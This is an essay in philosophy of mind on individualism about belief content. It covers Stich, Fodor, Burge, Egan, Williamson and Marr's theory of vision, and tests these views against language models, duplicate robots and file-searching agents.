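According to Stich's *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), when I say that someone believes that p, I mean that he is in a state similar to the one that would underlie my own sincere utterance of "p". The similarity can be partial, and it has several aspects. One is how far his other beliefs match mine, which Stich calls ideological similarity. Another is whether his words refer to the same things as mine.

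Stich illustrates ideological similarity with a thought experiment based on a real woman, Mrs T, who followed politics keenly and was deeply shocked by President McKinley's assassination in 1901. In her seventies a brain disease began to destroy her memory, and Stich supposes for simplicity that it did nothing else. Shortly before her death someone asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she replied at once that he was assassinated. But she could not say whether assassinated people die, what death is, or whether she herself was dead. Stich thinks we would no longer say that she believed McKinley was assassinated, though it would be hard to say exactly when she stopped believing it.

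We can write the proposal as a formula. If a is the person making the attribution and c is the context, then a speaks truly in saying "x believes that p" when

similarity(x's state, the state behind a's own "p"; c) ≥ threshold(c).

The context determines which similarities matter and how close the match must be. Belief attribution also depends on the observer, and it is vague because the threshold for a match isn't sharp.

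On this proposal, internal duplicates can differ in what we may truly say they believe. My word "water" refers to the liquid Adam drinks and not to the one his counterpart drinks, so Adam is more like me in that respect. In a conversation about chemistry, this difference might lead me to deny that the counterpart believes there is water nearby. If I am explaining why both men are walking to a river with buckets, the difference hardly matters, and I could say that both believe it. Putnam's later remark that how he would translate the Twin Earth word depends on why he was translating fits this well. The individualist's formula mentions only the two systems and their beliefs. If Stich was right, we must also specify who is describing them and for what purpose before we can ask whether duplicates share a belief.

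Stich concluded that a science of behaviour should not sort mental states in this way. Two researchers could describe the same patient differently because their own beliefs differ. Everyday attributions also group very different states together, since people may ascribe the same content to Einstein, to someone with brain damage and to a dog. This argument doesn't depend on his principle of psychological autonomy, and would apply even if no two creatures could ever be duplicates.

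Frances Egan accepted Stich's description of everyday attribution but rejected his conclusion. She argued that although computational theories of vision describe a mechanism in mathematical terms, scientists still need content to explain how running that mechanism amounts to exercising a mental capacity. Stich replied that this may be a different kind of content. On Egan's account, what a visual state represents depends on which features of the scene it tracks. Mrs T's memory loss would have had little effect on what her visual system tracked, so a scientist modelling that system would describe it the same way before and after her illness.

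He largely concedes Egan's other objection, that some branches of psychology do use ordinary beliefs and desires. His examples are research on biases in how people form beliefs and on how children come to understand other minds. In 1983 he assumed that all serious psychology would gradually turn into computational theory, but he now sees no reason to expect that. He adds that philosophers have hardly studied how explanation works in these fields, so the fields may be using some other notion of content. He is also puzzled that they succeed with such a vague and shifting tool.

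Part of the explanation may be that psychologists and the people they study usually live in the same world and speak the same language, so some of the factors that affect belief attributions hardly vary. If so, the success of these fields is evidence that belief attributions help to explain behaviour, but not evidence about how to describe a duplicate on another planet.

### Belief as what an interpreter would find

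Stich thinks that to attribute a belief is to describe an inner state indirectly. Davidson and Daniel Dennett think instead that to have beliefs is to be interpretable in a certain way. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel summarises this approach as the view that what something believes depends on the behaviour and environment that would guide an interpreter, and only indirectly on its brain. This is a minority view. When PhilPapers asked philosophers what grounds intentionality, the property of being about something, 15% of the 717 who answered favoured interpretation and 35% favoured causal or teleological theories.

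Internal duplicates can differ in belief because what someone believes depends partly on their environment. Davidson's interpreter looks for a reading on which the speaker is mostly rational and mostly right. On Twin Earth, the interpreter takes "water" to be about XYZ, because otherwise too many of the speaker's everyday beliefs would be false. Burge gave much the same reason.

Davidson's Swampman example shows that his account of belief depends on more than present behaviour and surroundings. An interpreter who considered only these would credit Swampman, a physical replica of Davidson, with Davidson's beliefs, but Davidson denies that it has any. So for him the relevant environment must include the one in which a speaker learned his words.

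Dennett puts more weight on prediction. His "intentional stance" is the strategy of interpreting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The same attributions work equally well for predicting what each of the two hospital copies will print. To predict what Adam and his counterpart will carry home in their buckets, we have to mention the liquid somewhere, but we could do this in describing the river and ascribe the same beliefs to both men. So an interpreter interested only in prediction could give duplicates different beliefs, but has less reason to do so than Davidson's interpreter.

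### Belief on the surface

Schwitzgebel calls such views "superficial", meaning that a system's deep architecture matters only through what it supports on the surface. He defends one himself. In his example, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them and to think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. The surface includes dispositions to have experiences and draw inferences, but not neural states. Whether a creature has the belief depends only on whether it has these dispositions, so an alien with a completely different interior could have it and a creature built just like us could lack it.

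Schwitzgebel writes that a believer's causal history doesn't matter, unless a creature needs the right history to have the dispositions at all. This suggests that the Swampman could have beliefs, but the disputed cases may fall under the exception. When Adam and his counterpart each see a river, they share a disposition to make the sound "water". But Burge would deny that the counterpart is disposed to say that there is water there, because that isn't what he says when he makes the sound. So a superficialist has to be an individualist if they describe dispositions by sounds and movements, but not if they describe them by what people say and do with those sounds and movements.

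The same choice comes up for AI systems. On Schwitzgebel's preferred view, belief involves conscious experience, and a system without any would be at best a borderline believer. To get round the question of machine consciousness he introduces "belief\*", which requires only dispositions to behave and cognitive dispositions that he defines in terms of them. A language model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets these conditions:

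- It consistently outputs this, or text of similar content, when someone asks.
- It often does so when the point is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely outputs the opposite or claims not to know.
- It draws the obvious conclusions.
- It keeps to all this unless it meets contrary evidence.

Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 did well on common knowledge such as the capital of France but did not meet the conditions in general. That March, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed the elements in the correct order and concluded that the answer was cobalt.

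He expects people to drop the asterisk, especially when they talk about robots. Suppose a nursing robot leaves some pills in a drawer and someone moves them while it is away. At pill time the robot rolls to the drawer. We would naturally say that it went there because it thought the pills were still there. People who say this know where the pills are but don't assume the robot knows too, so they avoid the mistake that three-year-olds make.

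The two hospital copies are disposed to print the same strings of characters, so an individualist might expect them to share every belief\*. But the definition mentions text "of similar content", so applying it requires deciding what the content of a printed sentence is. If the Earth model and the Twin Earth model both print "The river is full of water", whether they have the same belief\* depends on whether that string has the same content in both cases. Individualists and their opponents disagree about whether it does.

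### Creatures who can go and look

The nursing robot can find the drawer empty and change what it says. Shanahan thinks this sort of ability is central to belief. In *Talking About Large Language Models* he compares a man called Bob with BOT, a simple question-answering program. Both say that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Bob can check this against standards outside himself by looking it up, asking someone who knows, or arguing about it with his friends. BOT cannot, so Shanahan denies that it has beliefs in the full sense.

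Some readers took Shanahan to mean that a language model is just a next-token predictor and so cannot have beliefs. He rejects this interpretation in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). In the spirit of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, he is asking when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", and he makes no claim about what belief really is. He says the word's "natural home" is among living, active creatures. If you want to know whether a pot across the room is full of water, for example, you can ask a person to go and look, but a simple chatbot can't do that.

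Shanahan thinks we gradually need less caution in ascribing beliefs to a system as developers let it view images, then let it retrieve web pages and run code, and finally give it a body with a camera. Many current systems can search the web and run code, so by his standard we can speak of their beliefs with fewer reservations than we needed for BOT.

Shanahan's view also has a consequence for duplicates, such as two identical robots in different surroundings. One is in a kitchen, looking into pots. The other is in a sealed room, where a technician feeds it a recording that happens to match everything the kitchen robot's sensors pick up. Their internal states are the same, but only the kitchen robot is finding out whether a pot is full. If "belief" belongs with finding things out about a shared world, we have more reason to use the word for the kitchen robot. Shanahan could reply that the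 *ability* to check is what matters, and that the robot in the sealed room would have it if someone opened the door. The two robots would then be equally good candidates for belief.

### What everyday talk is evidence of

People talk about what chatbots believe, whether or not the chatbots can go and look at anything. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that this habit is evidence in favour of attributing beliefs to chatbots, though further facts could outweigh it. A person who credited a very simple chatbot such as ELIZA with a mind would be wrong. But a theory of belief that departs from what people ordinarily say has to justify doing so. The paper compares the word "belief" to the word "plant". Scientists may correct us about kelp, which is not a plant, but they still use our ordinary examples to work out which natural kind the word refers to.

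One argument against ascribing beliefs to a language model is that training it to predict the next token already explains its answers. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the two explanations may not compete. Anyone who completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" with "mortal" has both predicted a token and solved a logic problem, so a network could learn to reason while learning to predict. They add that "it predicts the next token" fits any output and so doesn't help us anticipate what the model will do, while an explanation in terms of mental states can.

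Grzankowski and colleagues disagree with Shanahan less than one might expect. He is happy to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "thinks" she wrote some paper, and they accept that a chatbot's beliefs may be much simpler than a person's. They disagree about how much this way of talking shows. As Shanahan points out, people also say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, and nobody treats this as evidence that the watch has beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues can answer that chatbots, unlike watches, give coherent replies on many topics. That is a good answer, but it makes the coherent replies the main evidence, and people's use of the word "believes" adds little.

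This simple notion of belief comes from Jerry Fodor. A system believes that p in this sense if it contains an internal state that has p as its content and plays the causal role of a belief. If the Earth model contains a state with the right causal role, so does its duplicate from Twin Earth. But the state must also have the right content. Everyday attributions of belief to chatbots give little guidance about content, because hardly anyone who says that a chatbot thinks the river is full of water has had to consider whether a duplicate on another planet thinks so too.

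## Arguments from causes and the prediction of behaviour

Individualists can argue from the idea that beliefs cause behaviour, without relying on how people use the word "believes". Whatever makes Adam pick up his bucket has to act on his muscles from inside his body, and everything inside his body is the same as in his counterpart's. If psychology studies such causes, a difference in the two men's surroundings or pasts seems irrelevant to it.

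### Taking someone's place

*Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* states the autonomy principle but gives little argument for it. Stich mentions in the paper that he had yet to find a psychologist who didn't think the principle obviously true. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich (2011) admits that he gave it little support because he too found it obvious. The 1978 paper does offer an example in which Jones answers an exam question by writing that there is no greatest prime number. Jones may know this, but if the person who told him had only been guessing, he would have believed it without knowing it and still written the same answer. Stich concludes that "what knowledge adds to belief is psychologically irrelevant."

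His 1983 book adds what he calls the replacement argument:

1. If an exact replica took your place, it would behave just as you would have.
2. Psychology sets out to explain behaviour.
3. So any property that you have and your replica lacks makes no difference to what psychology sets out to explain.
4. So psychology can do without such properties.

The first premise is false as it stands. If Stich signs the papers for his old car, he sells it, but a replica who signs in his place sells nothing, because the replica doesn't own the car. Stich answers with an example about industrial robots. A robot on a production line performs its millionth weld. If a new robot of the same make had replaced it a moment earlier, the new robot would have made the same weld, but as its first. "Performing its millionth weld" combines what the robot did with a fact about its past, and a theory of how the robot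 works only has to explain what it did. Stich treats selling a car in the same way, and limits the first premise to descriptions of behaviour that would also fit the replica.

Counting as behaviour only what replicas have in common saves the premise but makes the argument less persuasive, because it is then hardly surprising that we can explain behaviour by states the replicas have in common. Burge thinks that Adam fetches water and his counterpart doesn't, so he has no reason to accept the restriction.

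Fodor (1980), in *Methodological solipsism considered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology*, offers a better defence of individualism. When Elizabeth Bennet is rude to Darcy, she insults the man she will marry. A theory of her mind might explain why she was rude to Darcy, but it could hardly explain why she insulted her future husband. No science explains every event under every description. Fodor thinks only research can settle which descriptions of behaviour reveal a regular connection with its mental causes, and he bets that they will be ones that ignore a person's surroundings. But some regularities may show up only when we describe how people deal with the things around them, and a psychology that excludes such descriptions would miss them.

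### Symbols and their shapes

Fodor also had an argument from the way computers work. (Haugeland, in *Mind Design*, reprinted the paper among others on artificial intelligence.) It runs roughly as follows:

1. To believe or want something is to stand in a certain relation to a representation in one's head, which is something like a sentence.
2. Mental processes are computations on these representations.
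3. Computations respond to the form of a representation (roughly, its shape) and have no access to whether it is true or what it refers to.
4. A theory of how mental states cause behaviour should class the states by properties that mental processes can respond to.
5. So such a theory should class mental states without regard to their truth or to what they refer to.

Fodor calls the third premise the formality condition. The conclusion is a version of what he calls, following Putnam, methodological solipsism. Solipsism is the doctrine that nothing exists outside one's own mind. Fodor doesn't believe it, but he recommends that psychologists classify mental states without asking what exists outside the mind.

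To illustrate the formality condition, he imagines the mind as a computer with a memory tape and the senses as devices that write on it. The devices may record the surroundings accurately, or a demon may be typing the entries to deceive the machine. As long as the same symbols appear on the tape, the computation proceeds in the same way.

The fourth premise needs more support, and Fodor offers an example. John wants to meet a certain girl. She lives next door, but he thinks she is in Latvia. It is true of the girl next door that he wants to meet her, yet we would be wrong to predict that he will ring his neighbour's bell. His behaviour depends on how he represents her.

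This doesn't yet favour individualism. Burge also thinks that belief attributions should capture how a person thinks of something, which is why he cares about words that occur obliquely. To support individualism, Fodor needs a case in which people represent things in the same way but have different beliefs. His example is Sam and Misha, who each think "I'm ill". One may be right and the other wrong, so on the usual way of counting beliefs, theirs differ. But they behave alike, and to explain why, we need a way of classifying mental states that groups theirs together. Fodor recommends keeping both classifications. He therefore claims only that a theory of the causes of behaviour needs a sense in which duplicates share every belief, not that they do so in the everyday sense.

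In *States' rights*, Block and Bromberger doubt that form and content correspond as neatly as Fodor supposes. Suppose that someone's inner language contains a symbol shaped like the English word "bank". It might connect with thoughts about rivers when the conversation is about fishing, and with thoughts about money when it is about cheques. The symbol would then have one form and two contents. Fodor could say that these are two forms, distinguished by a hidden subscript. Block and Bromberger reply that his claim becomes almost trivial if every internal difference that affects a symbol's causal role counts as a difference in form. Fodor accepted the subscripts and admitted that the trick was boring.

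A language model in effect has such subscripts. The token "bank" begins as the same list of numbers in any text, and the layers turn it into a different list in a text about fish than in one about cheques. For such a model, the formality condition amounts to the claim that its processing depends only on its weights and activations, which nobody disputes. The disagreement is about the fourth premise, which uses what a process responds to as the basis for how a science should classify the states involved in it.

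### A robot's dream

Fodor's best-known example is SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote around 1970 to move simulated coloured blocks in response to instructions typed in English. It also describes the blocks' present arrangement, recalls earlier ones, makes simple plans and discusses its work with the user. Winograd arranged the computer's memory so that the data are what they would be if there were real blocks for the machine to perceive and move. Fodor describes the program as "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". He argues that all its beliefs are false and that this makes no difference to how it runs.

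Engineers could connect the same program to a camera and a mechanical arm that supplied the same data. The program would carry out the same steps, but its report that the red block is on the table would now be true. So the example does show that the same computation can run whether or not the things it is supposed to be about exist.

A belief can't be false unless it has a content, and the processing in Winograd's program SHRDLU doesn't determine whether "block" stands for a solid object or for an entry in the computer's memory. If it stands for an entry, most of the program's reports are true. Fodor discusses a machine that answers baseball questions. Asked which National League pitcher had won the most games since Dizzy Dean, it types "Robin Roberts, who won 28". Fodor says the programmer may choose to read this as a statement about Roberts, but the machine has no access to that reading.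 By the same reasoning, SHRDLU's beliefs about blocks are false only on Winograd's reading of them.

In 1980, Fodor agreed with anti-individualists that a person's surroundings help determine what they are thinking about. He believed that when he thinks of Roberts, something makes the thought about Roberts, presumably a causal relation between the two men. But he denied that psychologists could make a science of such relations. To state laws connecting thoughts about salt with salt, he argued, they would need a description of salt that figures in laws, such as "NaCl", and chemists have to supply it. Thoughts can be about anything, so psychologists would have to wait until every other science had finished.

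That objection is practical, and it carries less weight for some software than for people. If an agent only reads and writes files on a disk, its surroundings are a file system, which programmers designed and can describe completely. Researchers can therefore study how the agent's states relate to its files without waiting for results from chemistry.

Eugene Charniak, a computer scientist whose comment appeared beside Block and Bromberger's, thought that Fodor had no reason for regret, because a theory of how thoughts relate to the world could make no predictions that a purely formal theory didn't already make. He imagined a machine that names whatever we hold up to its camera. We show it a photograph of a food queue but feed it the signals that a banana would produce, and it reports a banana. The formal theory predicts this perfectly if we know what the signals are. To predict what the machine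 will report over the next hour, we would also have to know what will happen in front of the camera, or who is tampering with it.

### One token at a time

Language models make the individualist's point easy to state. With W for the weights and t for the text so far, the model's forecast is

p(next token | t, W).

The formula has no term for the surroundings. Someone who had the weights and the notes about bed 4 could calculate the probabilities for either hospital copy without knowing which hospital it was in. If E stands for everything in the deployment context and H for the training context, then

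p(next token | t, W, E, H) = p(next token | t, W).

Someone who knows the model's weights and the text could not predict the next token any better by learning more about the patient, the clerk or the people who wrote the training text. Stich's claim about replicas is strictly true for this narrow task.

It doesn't follow that the copies share their beliefs. The formula has no term for beliefs either, and would hold even if the model had none. If the absence of a term for the surroundings showed that they don't matter to psychology, the absence of a term for content would show that content doesn't matter either, including any content that duplicates must share. Stich came close to accepting that conclusion. According to *Stich, Content, Prediction, and Explanation in Cognitive Science* (1990), the autonomy argument in his 1983 book is meant to show that any predictions that content-based theories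 allow fall outside cognitive science. He wanted psychologists to classify brain states by their causal relations to stimuli, behaviour and one another, and to stop asking what the states are about.

Aydede (1993) argues in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism* that a psychology like that could never get started, because researchers need descriptions in terms of content at least while they are building a theory. His point applies well to neural networks. An engineer looking for the activations behind the reply about penicillin has an enormous number to search, so she would probably begin by comparing notes that report an allergy with notes that don't, which means sorting them by content. Aydede grants that his argument concerns how people discover theories. A finished account of the network might still be stated entirely in numbers.

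Most people who predict a chatbot's output have never seen its weights, and many can't see its prompt. A nurse who knows that the patient in bed 4 is allergic can predict that the model's answer will include this, since hospital records are usually right. She is using a fact about the patient to guess what is in the prompt. If she could read the prompt and calculate the output, knowing about the patient would no longer help her. An individualist can therefore accept that facts about the surroundings are useful as evidence of what is in the prompt.

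The formula also doesn't show how the weights got their values. Explaining why models trained on human writing tend to connect penicillin with allergy requires mentioning patients and doctors, because their experiences shaped the text. An individualist can call that an explanation of how the model acquired its internal state. The formula doesn't settle whether the history also gives the state its content.

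### Causal powers

Fodor's later argument, in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, doesn't depend on comparing the mind to a computer. Mahdavi and Zakeri, in *Examination of Fodor's Across-Context Test in Favour of Individualism*, trace it to two principles, which are the first two premises here:

1. Scientific psychology classes mental states by their causal powers, that is, by what they are able to bring about.
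2. The causal powers of a person's mental states depend only on that person's internal physical state.
3. Internal duplicates have the same internal physical state.
4. So their mental states have the same causal powers, and psychology must put them in the same class.

Fodor supports the second premise with an example. We could call every particle in the universe an "H-particle" whenever his coin is heads up. Turning the coin over would then change whether every particle is an H-particle, but nobody thinks it would affect what any of them can do. A relation to something elsewhere gives a thing new powers only if it changes the thing itself or how it acts. Egan reports that Fodor also thinks that if mental differences didn't depend on brain differences, we could no longer understand how the mind causes anything.

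The two hospital copies seem to be a counterexample. One copy's reply protects a patient from a dangerous drug, while the other's deprives a patient of a useful one. Fodor answers that we must compare powers across contexts. In his example, we find out whether two people's biceps are equally strong by asking whether both could lift the same things in the same circumstances. It doesn't matter if one of them can't lift his chair because someone has nailed it to the floor. The second hospital's copy would have protected the patient in the first hospital if it had been running there, so by this test the copies have the same powers. Mahdavi and Zakeri conclude that the test is sound.

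Robert Wilson objects that the argument uses "causal powers" in two senses. Scientists do classify things by what they can do, but those abilities often depend on a thing's place in a larger system. A planet, for example, must orbit a star. Fodor had considered this example and said that planets can be classified together because being a planet affects a body's path. But a rock just like the Earth, drifting alone through space, would follow the same path if it were put in the Earth's orbit. By the across-context test, the rock and the Earth have the same causal powers, yet astronomers classify them differently. So if "causal powers" covers what makes planets a kind, the second premise is false. If it covers only powers that pass the test, the first premise is false of astronomy, and Fodor needs another reason to think it is true of psychology.

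Burge makes a related point about hearts, which biologists class by what they do for the body they are in. An organ with the same physical make-up could have had the job of pumping waste in a different kind of creature. Burge accepts that the world affects people's minds only by affecting their bodies. Light from a river has to reach Adam's eyes before he can think about the river. But this claim is about the route by which causes act, and it leaves open how a science should class the causes and their effects. Egan agrees that Fodor's general claims about science are false, and that a psychology could break with individualism without being unscientific. She still thinks psychology will most likely be individualistic, because of what psychologists are trying to explain.

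Burge's example of the traveller raises a further difficulty for the across-context test. If Adam's counterpart came to Earth and both men asked for a glass of "water", they would get the same drink. But if Burge is right, Adam would have asked for water and his counterpart for twater, so their thoughts would have had different effects even in the same room.

Fodor revised his argument in *A Modal Argument for Narrow Content* (1991). (*Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws* cites it together with the 1987 chapter.) He adds the condition that a difference between two causes is a difference in causal power only if it is not a conceptual truth that causes that differ in that way have effects that differ in that way. For example, if a man has a sister, his children have an aunt. It would be silly to say that having a sister gives him the power to produce children with aunts,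 since this follows from what "aunt" means. Similarly, Fodor thinks, it follows from how we describe requests that a thought about water leads to a request for water and a thought about twater to a request for twater. How planets move is not a conceptual truth of this kind, since astronomers had to discover it.

This is a plausible way to set aside the difference between water and twater. It would work for every state that depends on a person's surroundings only if none of those states had distinctive effects that we must discover by observation.

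### The burglar's long night

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that knowledge can explain behaviour better than true belief does. He describes a burglar who ransacks a house all night, although the risk of discovery grows the longer he stays. A good explanation of why he stayed is that he knew there was a diamond in the house. Williamson thinks a true belief that there was one would be a worse explanation. The burglar might have had that belief only because someone told him there was a diamond under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer. He would then probably have given up after looking under the bed.

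People who know something are less likely than people who are right by luck to drop the belief as they learn more. This matters most when an action takes a long time. Jones can finish his exam answer before any new evidence reaches him, so Stich's example tests how useful knowledge is in the kind of case where we would expect it to be least useful.

The argument can be illustrated, with invented numbers, by an agent that looks for a file by opening one folder at a time. In every run the file is on the disk, and the agent believes that it is. In half the runs the agent knows this, because it has read a correct and current index. In the other half it relies on a note that puts the file in the wrong folder. Suppose that after each folder without the file, the agent gives up 2% of the time if it knows and 15% of the time if it doesn't. The chance that it is still searching after n such folders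 is then 0.98ⁿ or 0.85ⁿ, respectively. Someone who has been told only that the agent has a true belief must average the two to predict whether it is still searching.

| Folders opened without success | Agent knows | Agent is right but doesn't know | Agent has a true belief of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 85% | 92% |
| 10 | 82% | 20% | 51% |
| 20 | 67% | 4% | 35% |

Learning that the agent knows raises the forecast only from 92% to 98% after one folder, but from 51% to 82% after ten.

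An individualist can accept the whole table. The agents that know have an index in their prompt and the others have a note, so they differ internally. Anyone who read the prompts could make the better forecast without checking whether the index was correct. The same is true of the burglars, since only one of them has a story in his head about the bed. So far, the argument shows that "knows" predicts more than "believes", but a full description of the internal state might predict as much as "knows" does.

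Internal duplicates make a harder test. Let two copies of the agent start with the same weights and the same index. On the first disk the index is current. On the second, someone deleted the file an hour ago and left notices about the clear-out in one folder out of five. The first copy knows that the file is there, while the second has a false belief. Suppose that an ordinary folder without the file makes either copy give up 2% of the time, and a notice makes it give up half the time. On the second disk, the average chance of giving up at each folder is

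0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%.

After ten folders without success, 82% of the copies that know are still searching, compared with 29% of those with the false belief. The copies started as internal duplicates, yet whether they knew helps to predict what they do later.

This is compatible with the formula for the next token. Let aᵢ be what the agent does at step i, oᵢ what the disk sends back, and tᵢ the text after that step. The probability of a whole search is

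P(a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ | t₀, W, E) = ∏ᵢ p(aᵢ | tᵢ₋₁, W) · P(oᵢ | tᵢ₋₁, aᵢ, E).

The first factor describes the agent and the second describes the disk, but only the second has a term for the agent's surroundings. Each answer from the disk becomes part of the text for the next step, so E makes no difference to the first action but may make a large difference to the tenth. The two copies are no longer duplicates by the time one of them has read a notice.

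Stich imagines a human case of this kind, in which someone freezes him, ships him to Iceland and thaws him out a century or two later, atom for atom as he was. He still believes that it is the twentieth century and that there are strawberry farms nearby. At first his internal state will lead him to act as it would have at home, though looking out of the window might change that.

The individualist can reasonably reply that the formula will give the same 82% and 29% if we describe the copy's internal state at the start and the disk separately, so we don't need the word "knows". Williamson can answer that this explanation is too specific, because it covers only one prompt and one disk. "It knew the file was there" covers agents that found out in different ways and are searching different disks, which makes it more useful to someone who wants to understand persistence in general.

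Williamson argues that knowing is "prime", meaning that it is not a combination of an internal condition, such as a firm belief, and an external one, such as the file's being on the disk. His argument bears on whether such a combination could give us the same generality. Suppose that a log and a colleague's message both indicate to an agent that the file is there, and it is. In the first case, the agent relies on the log, which is working, while the message is a guess. In the second, it relies on the message, which comes from someone who has checked, while the log is broken and has printed the right answer by luck. The agent knows in both cases. Now combine the internal state from the first case with the surroundings from the second. The agent relies on a broken log and doesn't know. If knowing were just a combination of the two conditions, the agent would have to know here too, because the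 first case would meet the internal condition and the second would meet the external one.

This doesn't quite refute Stich's account of knowledge as a hybrid. He allows the non-psychological part of a hybrid to include relations between a person and the world, such as a memory being caused in the right way. An agent that relies on a broken log lacks the right relation to the file. But an individualist who predicts a long search from the agent's internal state and such relations is using much of the information that the word "knows" conveys. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call all of that information psychology.

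Fodor's two tests give different results here. The difference between knowing and having a false belief meets his 1991 condition, because it is not a conceptual truth that agents that know search for longer than agents with false beliefs. A stubborn agent might keep looking for a file that isn't there, and a timid one might give up on a file that is. But the difference fails the across-context test, because the second copy would have searched just as long as the first if it had been working on the first disk. That test is good for finding out what an agent would do wherever it was, but less useful for explaining how the agent fares with the disk it actually has.

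Williamson's argument is about knowledge. If he is right, we have a reason to explain some behaviour by states that duplicates need not share, which counts against individualism about explanation. But the two copies may still believe the same thing about the file, except that each copy's belief concerns its own disk. An individualist about belief can therefore agree with everything Williamson says about the burglar.

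## What sciences of representation do in practice

Williamson's burglar and Stich's replicas come from arguments about what psychology ought to explain. Burge recommended looking instead at what successful psychology already does, and Robert Francescotti agreed that there is hardly a better way to find out how psychology should sort contents. Both sides of the debate chose the same example, David Marr's theory of human vision, set out in *Vision* (1982). Burge thinks the theory supports him. In an interview with Carlos Muñoz-Suárez, he says that perceptual psychologists had assumed anti-individualism all along without stating it.

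### How edge detection works

Light forms a flat image at the back of each eye, and the visual system has to recover the shapes and positions of solid things from these images. Early in this process, it finds the places where brightness changes sharply, because these places often correspond to something in the scene, such as the edge of a table or the rim of a shadow.

Marr and Hildreth (1980), in *Theory of Edge Detection*, proposed a way of finding them. Suppose that a row of points in an image has these brightness values:

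10, 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50, 50.

The differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 10, 20, 10, 0, 0, and the differences between those are 0, 10, 10, −10, −10, 0. Brightness rises fastest between 20 and 40, which is exactly where the last list changes from positive to negative. Marr and Hildreth call such a place a zero-crossing. For a whole image, with I(x, y) as the brightness at each point, they look for the places where

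∇²G ∗ I(x, y)

passes through zero. G is a bell-shaped curve (a Gaussian) that blurs the image by averaging each point with its neighbours. The symbol ∇² stands for the two-dimensional version of taking differences twice, and ∗ for applying the result at every point. A narrow G picks up fine detail such as a scratch, and a broad one picks up gradual changes such as a soft shadow.

Marr and Hildreth chose this filter because of what scenes are like. Brightness changes in an image come from changes in the lighting, in the distance or angle of a surface, or in how much light the surface reflects. These changes are local, so the filter should average nearby points and leave out distant ones. It should also respond only to a limited range of scales. These two requirements conflict, and the Gaussian is the best compromise between them. They point out that the visual world doesn't consist of "ripply,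 wave-like primitives" that spread out and overlap. In a world that did, the same filter would still find zero-crossings, but the creature could learn little from them about the things around it.

Other parts of the theory rely on other regularities. Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points are enough to work out their arrangement in space if the points belong to a rigid body and don't all lie in one plane. A visual system that treats moving points as parts of a rigid body whenever it can will usually be right on Earth, because most things here are rigid.

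### Cracks and shadows

Burge built an argument on these regularities in his 1986 paper *Individualism and Psychology*. Egan sets it out in seven steps, which come down to these:

1. The theory describes visual states by what they represent.
2. What they represent depends on the things that normally cause them.
3. Other things could normally have caused the same states in a person's eyes and nervous system.
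4. Those states would then have represented something else, although the person's physical history was the same.
5. The theory sorts some visual states by what they represent.
6. So it puts the states of some physical duplicates into different kinds, and individualism is false of it.

Burge considers a kind of case in which narrow shadows normally cause a certain visual state, and a crack of the same size occasionally causes it too. The state represents a shadow, so someone who is in it while looking at a crack is misperceiving the crack. In another possible world there are no such shadows, and cracks always cause the state. Burge thinks the state would then represent a crack, and the person would be seeing correctly.

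Nobody in this example speaks a language or relies on experts, so doubts about the arthritis patient don't affect it. It also draws on how a science assigns content, whereas the Twin Earth stories draw on what we would say about someone's beliefs. But Burge has to extend that scientific practice to worlds without shadows, which vision scientists had no reason to discuss.

Gabriel Segal rejects the second step. He holds that the state has the same content in both worlds, and that this content covers both cracks and shadows. He argues, in a passage Egan quotes, that what a state represents at one stage of processing depends on what the next stage uses. If the later stages do the same thing with the state whether a crack or a shadow caused it, the theory gives no reason to choose the more specific content. Egan replies that we can imagine endless normal causes for the same state. The shared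 content would then have to be a huge list of alternatives, and it would explain no more than a description of the pattern in the image.

For cracks and shadows, Segal's proposal seems reasonable, since "thin dark mark" covers both without a list. It is harder to apply to an example of Martin Davies's that appears in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*. One component of a creature's visual system, the "visex", works out features of a surface from the differences between the two eyes' images. A physically identical component in another creature's hearing, the "audex", works out properties of sounds. If someone swapped the two components, neither creature would behave any differently. It is hard to think of a single content that fits both the curve of a surface and the quality of a sound. (Segal could insist on comparing whole creatures, and these two are not duplicates.)

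### Content as a gloss

Egan objects mainly to the first step. She thinks the theory proper consists of the mathematical functions the visual system computes, and that talk of scenes and surfaces helps readers understand it. She points out that Marr called the formula ∇²G ∗ I "a precise specification of what the retina does". He also warned that the "edges" and "bars" of early vision are features of the image and needn't correspond to anything in the scene.

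Egan then imagines moving a person to a world where different things cause her visual states. If Burge were right, Marr's theory would be true of her before the move and a different theory afterwards. Egan finds this implausible, because the person's eyes and brain would go on computing the same functions.

Egan compares the use of content to James Clerk Maxwell's representation of Michael Faraday's lines of force as liquid flowing through tubes, which made unfamiliar mathematics easier to follow. Similarly, interpreting a visual system's states as being about surfaces and distances lets us recognize that its mathematics amounts to seeing. In 1992 she called such an interpretation an explanatory model, and in later work a gloss. The gloss attributes wide content because we want to know how the system manages in the world it is in. In another world we would gloss the same states differently.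 On this account, the theory is individualistic even though the content is wide.

One difficulty is that the environment seems to play more than an expository role in Marr's explanations. *Content individuation in Marr's theory of vision* distinguishes a "what" part of his explanations, which describes the processing, from a "why" part, which brings in the environment. Marr's illustration was a cash register, which adds rather than multiplies because of how shopping works. The order in which you buy things shouldn't change the bill, and buying nothing should cost nothing. The machinery would be the same if a farmer used it to count sheep, but describing the machinery wouldn't explain why adding is the right thing for a cash register to do. Similarly, the argument for the Gaussian filter begins with facts about scenes, and without them there would be no reason to prefer it to many other filters.

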